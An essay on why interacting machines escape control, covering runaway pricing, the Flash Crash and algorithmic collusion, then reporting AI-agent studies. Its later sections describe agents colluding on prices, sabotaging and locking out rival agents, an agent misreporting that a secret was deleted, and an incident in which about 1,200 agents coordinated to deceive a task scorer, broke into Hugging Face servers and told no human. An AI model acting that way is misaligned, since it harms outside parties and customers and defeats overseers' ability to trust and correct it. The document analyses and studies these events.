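The Amazon Echo, a voice-operated assistant, does badly by this standard. In 2018, a woman reported that hers had recorded a private conversation with her husband and sent it to one of his employees. Amazon explained that the device had misheard a series of commands. Robbins points out that this explanation gave other owners little help in preventing a repeat. They didn't know which sounds would act as inputs, the list of possible outputs changed with each software update, and the device seemed to have no boundaries.

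Even a perfect envelope does not make every use acceptable. Robbins thinks people who are refused a loan deserve a reason, so an opaque program should not make that decision, however precisely its owner has specified the inputs and outputs. He also warns that an envelope can itself be unethical. If driverless cars would be safe only on roads without cyclists, people should know this before the cars arrive, while they can still decide the envelope isn't worth it.

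### Is any of this new?

Floridi has also drawn political conclusions from his account of information. In *The Green and the Blue*, an essay on what he calls the mature information society, he argues that a society consists of relations rather than of individuals put together like Lego bricks. In the *Colloquy*, he compares people to roundabouts, which are real but would not exist without roads.

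Grunwald, in *The information society*, calls this a "grand narrative" and asks what digital technology contributes to it. Only five of the 69 articles in Floridi's proposed constitution for such a society use terms related to information, and "modern society" could replace "information society" in most of the essay with little loss. Grunwald also asks whose maturity is at issue if individuals are no longer the basic elements of politics. Control raises the same difficulty, because a relation can't switch anything off and somebody still has to have the power to do so.

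One could also ask Grunwald's first question about enveloping. Railways needed tracks and level crossings, and people began to set their clocks by railway time long before there were computers. Grunwald suggests part of an answer when he praises Floridi's notion of "infraethics", the layer between people's moral rules and their actions. He says software now occupies this layer and regulates action far more strongly than older technologies did. For example, a search engine's ranking influences what people see and what they do next, although nobody voted for it. A company can also change a program or its terms of use within days, while moving a railway line takes years.

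### Who designs the surroundings?

If the surroundings largely determine what machines and people can do, being able to switch off a machine gives a person less control than one might expect. The customer who prefers cash can leave her phone at home, but the shop still won't accept cash. Robbins also considers bystanders, such as a cyclist who meets a driverless car on the way to work. She cannot switch the car off, and her best chance of control was before anyone allowed it on the road.

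But often nobody asks the people affected, because there is no single moment of decision. In the shop, each customer chose only how to pay for one purchase. Some places have laws requiring shops to accept cash, which settle whether cash should remain an option, a question no customer was deciding at the time. Brey (2014) recommends a "structural ethics" that studies how artefacts contribute to the moral effects of whole arrangements, without treating the artefacts as moral agents. That approach seems right here, since neither the card reader nor any one customer made the shop stop taking cash.

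Robbins's list is also less helpful when a machine's inputs come from another machine. In the invented example of two bookselling programs, the shopkeepers could know everything on the list for each program, both programs could stay within their boundaries, and the book's price could still keep rising. A maximum price would stop the rise, but someone would have to study the programs together to see that they needed one.

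## Why can each machine be under control and the whole not?

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a classic work on how flies develop. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than a million dollars each. Eisen thought the prices were a joke until he reloaded the page the next day and found that both had gone up.

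He kept watching and noticed a pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, a loop gain of about 1.268.

At that gain, a price of $100 becomes $127 after one round, $161 after two and $204 after three. It passes $1,000 in the tenth round and $10,000 in the twentieth. After 52 rounds, which take less than two months at one round a day, it is over $23 million. The calculation fits the real prices closely. Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57 one evening, and eight more rounds bring that price to within $50 of the 18 April peak.

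Neither program malfunctioned. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and charged enough to cover buying the book from another seller. Both rules are sensible against a human competitor who keeps her price fixed. If she charged $50, profnath's program would set its price at $49.92 and bordeebook's at $63.53, and both prices would stay there.

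The prices would also have stayed within reason if the gain had been below 1. Suppose bordeebook had charged $20 plus 80% of profnath's price. The gain would then be 0.9983 × 0.8, or about 0.8, and a price that started at $200 would fall to $180, then $164, then $151, and settle at about $99. In general, if *g* is the gain, the distance from the resting price after *n* rounds is *g*ⁿ times the distance at the start. That distance shrinks if *g* is between 0 and 1 and explodes if *g* is above 1. (With many sellers, the equivalent test uses the whole table of who reacts to whom and by how much.)

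In the simplest case, each machine can be under control and the whole not because each owner controls one factor and nobody controls the product. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, make the general point that good behaviour by a system's components doesn't always produce a good result for the system. They also define emergent behaviour as behaviour that nobody can deduce from the single components. The book price wasn't emergent in this sense. Each seller had only one of the two pricing rules, but anyone who had both could have worked out the price on a pocket calculator.

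On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Profnath had noticed the prices, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). Bordeebook's new price was again about 1.27 times profnath's, which suggests that bordeebook's program was still running as before.

### Speed, variety and coupling

The sellers had weeks to notice because there was only one round a day. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried about machines that leave people much less time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people can be too slow to control a machine even when they are entitled to stop it and know how. For example, a driver may see a wall but brake too late to avoid hitting it. Wiener concluded that if nobody can interfere with a machine once it has started, people had better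 be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had discussed, published a refutation in the same year. He held that a machine has no will of its own, and that nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. The book price is consistent with this, because nothing came out of the two programs that the sellers hadn't put in, but the sellers had done so separately. Wiener's advice doesn't quite cover the case either, because each seller could have been sure of his own purpose.

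Even a fast supervisor may have too few ways to respond. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out his law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) for a regulator who tries to hold an outcome steady while disturbances vary. Suppose a program can go wrong in four ways, and any given response leads to a different outcome for each. Each response then gives the desired outcome for at most one of the four problems, so the supervisor needs at least four responses. Under the same condition, a regulator with *R* responses to *D* disturbances can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*.

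Suppose two such programs interact and each combination of troubles needs its own response. There are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, so a supervisor with four responses can deal with at most four of them. With ten programs there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million.

Hiring a second supervisor may not solve the smaller problem, even though two people with four responses each have 16 pairs of responses between them. If the right response to one program depends on what the other is doing, and each supervisor sees only her own program, they will often pick the wrong pair, even if both are excellent at their jobs.

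Ashby's law gives the minimum range of responses a controller needs, and this example makes the strong assumption that each kind of trouble needs its own response. Often one response, such as switching everything off, deals with many kinds of trouble. Whether people can use it without doing too much harm depends on what else relies on the machine.

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, studied such dependence in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought some accidents are almost inevitable in systems with two features. One is interactive complexity, where small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand. The other is tight coupling, where there is so little slack that one step follows quickly from another and nobody can isolate the part that failed. A nuclear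 plant has both features, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but so loosely coupled that a problem in one department rarely stops the others from working.

Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. Complex systems are better run by people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems are better run by a central authority with drilled responses, because there is no time to improvise. He warned that safety devices can make matters worse by adding new parts that interact.

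In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) questioned whether such accidents are inevitable. They pointed to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where well-trained teams run hazardous operations with very few serious failures. But these teams share a purpose and talk to one another constantly, while rival trading firms do neither.

### The Flash Crash

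On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The standard account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and securities. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its summary, which gives the sequence of events almost second by second.

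The day was already bad, with investors worried about Greek debt. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., the value of standing offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas in an earlier sale of this size, the same company had used manual trading and several programs and taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

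High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. In doing so they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, many back and forth. The selling program sold faster because volume rose, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The price fell by about 3% in those four minutes.

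Such a rule begins to feed itself when each contract the program sells causes it to sell more than one other. If each sale leads to *k* contracts of trading over the next minute, as other traders pass the contract around, the program will sell another 0.09*k* contracts in response. When *k* is 5, that is 0.45 contracts, and the effect dies out. When *k* is 12, it is 1.08, and the effect grows. The threshold is about 11. The fund chose the 9%, but it did not control *k*, which depended on how other traders behaved. This estimate is simplified, since most of that day's volume had other sources, but it shows why a rule that is harmless in a calm market can be dangerous in a nervous one.

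By then, trading volume had become a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Standing offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The selling program kept selling as the price rose, until about 2:51.

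Conditions in the share markets got worse after the E-Mini had started to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had safeguards that paused their programs for human review when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, how much their firms stood to lose, and whether something terrible had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but could follow only some of the shares. A significant number withdrew altogether.

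Each pause was prudent for the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed the buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with token quotes, which firms had posted at absurd prices only because they were required to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 values, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

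This is an unusually clear example of Perrow's warning about safety devices. The exchange's five-second pause stopped everyone at once, while each firm's own pause stopped only that firm and left the sell orders in place. A trading firm's risk manager could truthfully have reported that her machine was under control, because it had switched itself off as she intended.

### Did high-frequency traders cause it?

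Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the futures regulator, wrote in *Crash Cart*, his statement on the report, that "there was no one culprit". Others found this unsatisfying. The fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, which makes it an unlikely sole culprit, and many financial advisers blamed the high-frequency traders instead.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined confidential records of every E-Mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading volume and position size, and classified the 16 most active middlemen as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts never held a net position of more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The relation between their trading and second-by-second price movements was the same during the crash as on the earlier days.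 Slides for an earlier version of *The Flash Crash* conclude flatly that high-frequency traders did not cause it.

The evidence shows only that these traders didn't start behaving differently, and the same rule can have different effects on different days. Profnath's rule was the same whether its competitor was a person or bordeebook's program. Steady behaviour also didn't help the market here. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders tended to buy just before prices rose, and that they sold about 2,000 contracts while the price was falling fast. Slower middlemen, whose behaviour *did* change that day, kept what they had bought until after the five-second pause.

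Another paper with the same main title, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, points to another possible cause, a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that normally keeps prices for the same thing in line across different markets. Without it, a large seller in one market can rely only on the buyers in that market. According to an account of this research in INSEAD Knowledge, share prices diverged across trading venues just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. The American government later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash with orders that he meant to cancel, though the fund's sale and the state of the market seem enough to explain it without him.

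Much of this dispute is about what counts as a cause. The fund's sale may have triggered the crash while high-frequency traders amplified it and the failure of arbitrage kept help away. For control, it's probably more useful to ask what would have prevented the crash. A price limit in the selling program might well have been enough. Long-term sellers sold roughly 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, so middlemen willing to hold that many, instead of 4,000, might also have been enough. The fund could have set the price limit that afternoon, but no single party could have supplied the middlemen.

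### Crashes that last less than a second

The Flash Crash took minutes, but share prices can also move too fast for people to follow. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 such moves in American share prices from 2006 to 2011, which is a dozen or more for every trading day. In each, the price changed by more than 0.8% and ticked at least ten times in one direction without turning back, all within 1.5 seconds, and one crash lasted only 25 milliseconds.

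For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, a person needs at least about a second to notice a signal and physically respond. Johnson and colleagues found that the statistical pattern of the events changed at about these durations. Events lasting more than a second followed a power law, as price movements tend to over longer periods. In a power law, moves of every size occur, and larger ones are rarer in a regular proportion. The pattern broke down when they included shorter events. They interpret this as a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

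Their explanation is crowding. In their model, *N* traders each watch the last *m* price movements, recorded as ups and downs, and act on whichever of their strategies has worked best lately. There are 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies. A program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple, so *m* is small and there are few strategies. With 1,000 traders and *m* = 3, there are only 16 strategies, each shared by more than 60 traders on average. Traders using the same strategy buy and sell together without copying one another or even knowing that the others exist. With *m* = 12, there are 8,192 strategies, and two traders seldom use the same one.

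The model yields formulas for how far prices swing. In the crowded case, the typical swing is at least

*N* × √(1 − 2^(−2(*m*+1))) / (√3 × 2^((*m*+1)/2)),

which comes to about 144 for *N* = 1,000 and *m* = 3, in the model's own units. In the uncrowded case it is roughly √*N* × √(1 − *N*/2^(*m*+1)), or about 30 for *N* = 1,000 and *m* = 12. The swing also grows in proportion to *N* when strategies are few, but only with its square root when they are many. If this is right, a market can become less stable as firms add more simple, fast programs, even if every one of them is well designed.

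Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, instead blamed mini flash crashes on market rules, and in particular on a type of order called an intermarket sweep order. Shares in one company trade on many exchanges. American rules protect the best price on each of them, but not the next-best prices behind it. A sweep order lets an exchange trade at once without checking the others, provided the sender also takes the best price elsewhere.

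Suppose somebody wants to sell 1,000 shares immediately. Exchange A has a buyer for 100 at $20.00 and buyers for 900 more at $19.80. Exchange B has a buyer for 100 at $19.99 and buyers for 1,000 more at $19.98. The seller may send 100 shares to B, enough to fill the order at its best price, and the other 900 to A. This one careless order, without many machines involved, makes the price on A crash by 1% in an instant, even though B still had buyers for 1,000 shares at $19.98.

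Johnson and colleagues had considered whether a rule might be responsible. They observed that sudden rises are about as common as sudden falls, and took this to count against any rule that applies only to falls. But this doesn't exclude sweep orders, which work equally well for buying and selling. The change of pattern at human reaction times fits the crowding theory but doesn't identify who traded, and Johnson and colleagues say that deciding between explanations may require data on who did.

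More recent work has not settled the matter. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) extends earlier research on 2007 and 2008 to the years 2014 and 2021, by which time machines did almost all the trading. It deliberately avoids relying on a model, and it mentions the behaviour of human traders as another possible mechanism. Under any of these explanations, nobody could have stepped in during the event itself. (American exchanges now block trades too far from a share's recent price, but under the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), a share must spend 15 seconds at the limit before trading in it pauses.)

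### Prices that settle too high

A low loop gain would have kept the price of the flies book from spiraling, but pricing programs can also settle at a stable price that benefits their owners and hurts everyone else.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello had two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program repeatedly set a price, then received the other's price and its own profit. The programs had no way to communicate, no instructions to cooperate and no information about how demand worked.

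They used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. A program keeps a table with an estimated value, *Q*, for each price it could charge after each pair of previous prices. After every round it replaces the old estimate with

(1 − α) × *Q* + α × (profit + δ × the best *Q* available next).

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much weight it gives future profit. At first the program tries many prices at random. Over time it charges the price with the highest estimate more and more often.

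In the main version of the market, each unit cost 1 to make. Firms that competed normally would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. On the paper's profit scale, where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level, the programs typically ended between 70% and 90%. With three or four firms, the figure was lower but still above 50%.

To find out whether the programs had merely failed to learn to compete, Calvano and his colleagues forced one of them to cut its price. The other cut its own price in the next round, and over several rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices. Such a reaction can make undercutting unprofitable. Under the paper's assumptions about demand, a firm that undercuts the monopoly price earns about 0.41 in that round instead of 0.34. If the rival's response then brings both firms down to the competitive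 price for even one round, the firm earns about 0.22 and loses more than it gained. In terms of loop gain, the high price is stable because disturbances shrink. This stability is bad for customers and harder to notice than runaway prices would be.

One simulation with two firms and fixed demand doesn't prove much about real shops. The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and few sellers would accept bad prices for that long, although they could train a program in a simulation first. An earlier column on the same research, republished by Naked Capitalism, acknowledged that there was no real-world evidence yet of programs learning to collude on their own.

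Some evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied its effects in the working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). They couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as far more frequent repricing. Profit margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that appeared to have adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby.

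Places with exactly two stations provide stronger evidence. Margins there didn't change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. The rise began only about a year later, as one might expect if the programs needed time to learn. If the software had only helped a station judge what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern is consistent with a joint outcome, since neither station's program produced the rise alone. The study still infers which stations had the software, and it can't show what the programs had learned or whether their owners understood it.

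Language models seem to need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4, now an old model, in a market like Calvano's. The instructions, in ordinary English, were to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents set prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in wording made a large difference. Agents reminded that lower prices bring more sales charged less than the others, though still more than competitive firms would. The agents' written plans often included avoiding a price war.

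So if her competitors used similar agents, a shopkeeper could raise a product's price across a whole market by choosing one harmless-looking sentence over another, and she would probably never find out.

### What a watcher would notice

The book's price was easy to notice because it was ridiculous, yet it still took a curious customer to expose it. If bordeebook had charged 1.0037 times profnath's price instead of 1.27 times, the gain would have been about 1.002. The price would still have doubled in just under a year, but it would have risen by only about 0.2% a day, which a visitor would hardly have noticed. Sellers now have more such programs to watch. Chen, Mislove and Wilson note in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* that pricing tools have become available to small sellers, and The Markup reports that programs competing to be Amazon's default seller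 make its prices more volatile. A slow upward drift is harder to see when prices jump about all day.

During the Flash Crash, traders could see the price falling but not why, and in the worst 15 seconds they could do nothing useful with what they saw. The sub-second events were harder to see. A person watching the screen might have caught a flicker, and counting the events took a search through millisecond records.

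Collusion between pricing programs is different because a supervisor sees nothing wrong on her screen. Prices are steady, both programs are running, and profits are up. A supervisor at either firm would report a success, and on one reading she would be right, since the outcome fits her firm's purposes. But she may be lucky rather than in control, because she couldn't have brought it about without the other firm's program. Customers lose out, and they have no competitive price to compare with the one they pay.

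The law also gives people little reason to look for collusion. According to the column in Naked Capitalism, collusion isn't illegal in most countries if firms reach it without communicating or explicitly intending it. Authorities assumed that people would rarely manage this, and that it would be almost impossible to detect if they did.

An investigator can still test for collusion. She could have one program cut its price and see whether the other responds with a cut that only makes sense as a punishment, as Calvano and his colleagues did. This requires access to at least one of the programs. Without it, she needs a long record of prices from many places, including some with only one seller. The economists who studied German petrol stations had such a record because the stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013, but they still had to guess which stations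 were using the software.

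## What has happened when AI agents met one another?

Researchers can follow an encounter between AI agents in much more detail than one between pricing programs. Pricing programs leave behind only prices, so economists have to guess what the programs have learned. AI agents also leave messages, and many write out some reasoning before they act, although that reasoning may be incomplete or misleading.

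An agent that does damage among other agents might have done the same damage alone. Distinguishing joint outcomes from single-agent failures therefore requires asking whether the same thing would have happened with only one agent present.

### Two agents that kept replying

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents their own email accounts, virtual computers and long-term memory, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents talked to people and to one another on Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner who could change its permissions, but other people could also message it.

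Several of the worst failures involved only one agent and one person. A researcher asked Ash, an agent she didn't own, to keep a secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its own email set-up instead. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website. Ash also gave another researcher who didn't own it a list of 124 emails, most of which didn't concern him.

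In another test, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to compare notes with an agent called Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the copy's. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did nothing about it, and Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

In the other test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The agents also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for messages from Ash.

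This exchange was a joint outcome, since neither agent could have kept it going alone, but a person started it and told both to keep replying. It used few tokens, under 7,000 a day. Each message led to exactly one reply (a loop gain of 1), so the conversation neither died out nor grew. If there had been three agents, each answering every message from the other two, the tenth round of replies would have contained 1,024 messages.

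The idea for these tests came from a false alarm. Some agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took down the agent Flux. In fact, a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. The real loop, by contrast, ran for over a week before the owner intervened.

In other ways, too, the agents were less independent than they looked. People started most of the agents' actions, and the scheduled check-ins that should have let the agents act unprompted often failed. Even when told to work on their own, the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions. Shapira and colleagues looked for failures that *can* happen, so their results don't show how common such failures are.

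### Who was posting on Moltbook?

After wiping its email, Ash posted a long account of what had happened on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. Another agent then put Ash on its "arrests" list for "credential theft". Ash's owner had asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it, and the other agent's owner may have given instructions as well, though a visitor could easily have thought the two agents had started the quarrel by themselves.

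Moltbook had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues, which made it look like a huge natural experiment. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats it as a society of agents with no human users in the interaction loop. But according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality, topics and posting habits, so the agent works more like a programmable persona than an independent actor. The paper also found people who had bypassed the agents-only check and were running spam campaigns.

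For an ordinary Moltbook agent, both descriptions could be true. The person who wrote its files is out of the loop for each post, but she exercised a good deal of control beforehand. It is less clear how much of that control she keeps, because the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite their own files of the same kind. The spammers, however, are people posting on a site where only agents are supposed to post.

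Other parties could influence the posts too. *Form Without Function* (2026) notes that every agent on the site also follows instructions in the platform's files, so whoever edits those files can influence all the agents at once. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. An owner who read a strange post by her agent therefore could not be sure where it came from.

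One early craze was "Crustafarianism", a religious-sounding way of writing about memory and identity. It might have emerged among the agents, or a few owners might have started it as a joke. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces alone can't show how much of the activity humans prompted. A post that an owner requested looks the same as one that an agent wrote on schedule, and only the owner's files and logs could distinguish them.

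It is also unclear how much the agents on Moltbook interacted. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found short chains of contact between agents, as in human networks, but suggests that the site may be only a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of what agents do without human involvement, though it is better evidence that outsiders can't tell whether people are involved.

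### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more controlled test. The company gave three copies of one of its Claude models access to the same Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Researchers observed them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

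All the models quickly treated the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage those agents. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. A run could end when one agent locked the others out, when all but one gave up, or when the agents reached a truce. It could also continue without ending.

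According to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions*, the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, settled about 60% of their runs by force and left dozens of others unresolved. Mythos 5, one of the newest, ended 98% of its runs in a truce.

The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended, so it makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs, one agent locked the others out and only later restored their access and made peace. The eventual truce would have been little help to anyone who needed the program to work in the meantime. Anthropic says more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action more quickly.

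In many truces, the agents behaved well. They apologised in their notes, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to intervene. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to find out which language performed best. The agent assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The other two lost, accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. A human team might well settle a dispute this way, but the agents invented this procedure themselves. If their instructions had come from three different people, two of those people would have lost out without being consulted.

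A single agent with one of these instructions would presumably have rewritten the program without a fight, so the conflict arose from the agents' interaction. It also depended on bad decisions by individual agents, which could have asked what was going on before sabotaging another agent's work. Anthropic set up the conflict deliberately, though it says that behaviour in real deployments inspired the test. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often agents fight in ordinary use, but they do show that the choice of model can make a large difference to how the same contradictory orders turn out.

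### Too much alike

Agents can cause trouble by behaving alike, even when there is no conflict between them. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a shared software project at the same time, 18 of them gave their working copy the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

That coincidence was harmless, but another was wasteful. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with programs that sent requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. An agent doing this alone might have got its jobs through slightly faster. The result resembles the crowding that Johnson and colleagues suspected in share trading, where many fast programs use the same few strategies. Anthropic's agents probably chose the same strategy because they ran on the same model.

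Similar agents can also collude easily. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and even when they had no way to talk, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Discussion doesn't always lead a group of agents to the right answer, even when they all want to find it. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. When groups chose wrongly, their members either didn't mention what only they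 knew or didn't press the point once a consensus had formed.

Naming games offer a simpler way to study how a group settles on a shared choice. Two agents each pick a name from a list and score if they pick the same one, and their past results inform later choices. Over many meetings, a population can come to use one name although nobody has proposed it. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports on this game played by language models. When the list was the whole alphabet, the agents favoured "A" from the beginning, and the populations settled on it.

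With only two names to choose from, the populations chose M over Q, X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs of each game. They chose F over J in 24 runs out of 40. The paper also counts this result as a collective bias, but a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so the result may be due to chance.

A group can turn a mild preference into a near certainty. Suppose each of 23 agents independently starts with M 60% of the time, and the group then adopts whichever name most of them started with. The group will end up with M about 84% of the time, and a group of 101 agents will do so about 98% of the time. Real naming games are more gradual, but the arithmetic shows why testing one agent can give a poor idea of what many will do. It didn't matter whether the populations said M or Q, and anyone who cared could have chosen the name in advance.

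### A message board nobody planned

The largest known case of coordination among agents began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. It had also switched off some safeguards that normally restrict hacking, to measure what the models could do.

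METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They attribute about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The research model was never meant for release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the model was trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things.

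ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken in the intended way. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on a software service the agents shared. Other agents found it and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

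Most of the agents were trying to fool the program that scored their work. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the data that counted as proof of success. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so they could have passed by submitting the data. The agents told newcomers to expect the check, and as a result hundreds of agents spent days on ways to deceive it.

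They organised this work in some detail. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. For experiments likely to ruin the task of the agent running them, others recruited agents that had little computing budget left, so that the group could learn from the result. An agent could announce a plan and wait for a veto, though one waited only about 40 seconds. As in the naming games, some conventions spread without anyone imposing them. One agent made itself an inbox because the main message list had grown too long, and another later came across such an inbox and copied the idea.

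The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this search for clues. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, another reproduced the method and posted it on the board, and hundreds abandoned other projects to join. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack.

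METR and OpenAI describe the motive a little differently. OpenAI's report says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might have solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so most evidently had both reasons.

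The attack was largely a joint outcome. Agents built on one another's discoveries, and METR judges that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone. Individual agents were already willing to cheat, but the group gave them a further excuse. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was out of scope, but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

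A few agents showed restraint. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it could use a compromised account to email a dataset's owner, and obeyed when a third agent vetoed this as social engineering. But no agent alerted a human, and METR's search found only three to six that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no one to tell. The agents in Anthropic's test had sometimes asked for a human, so agents' willingness to do so may depend a lot on the setting.

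### What the overseers knew

People at OpenAI had seen signs of all this well before the attack. Its report and METR's give the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
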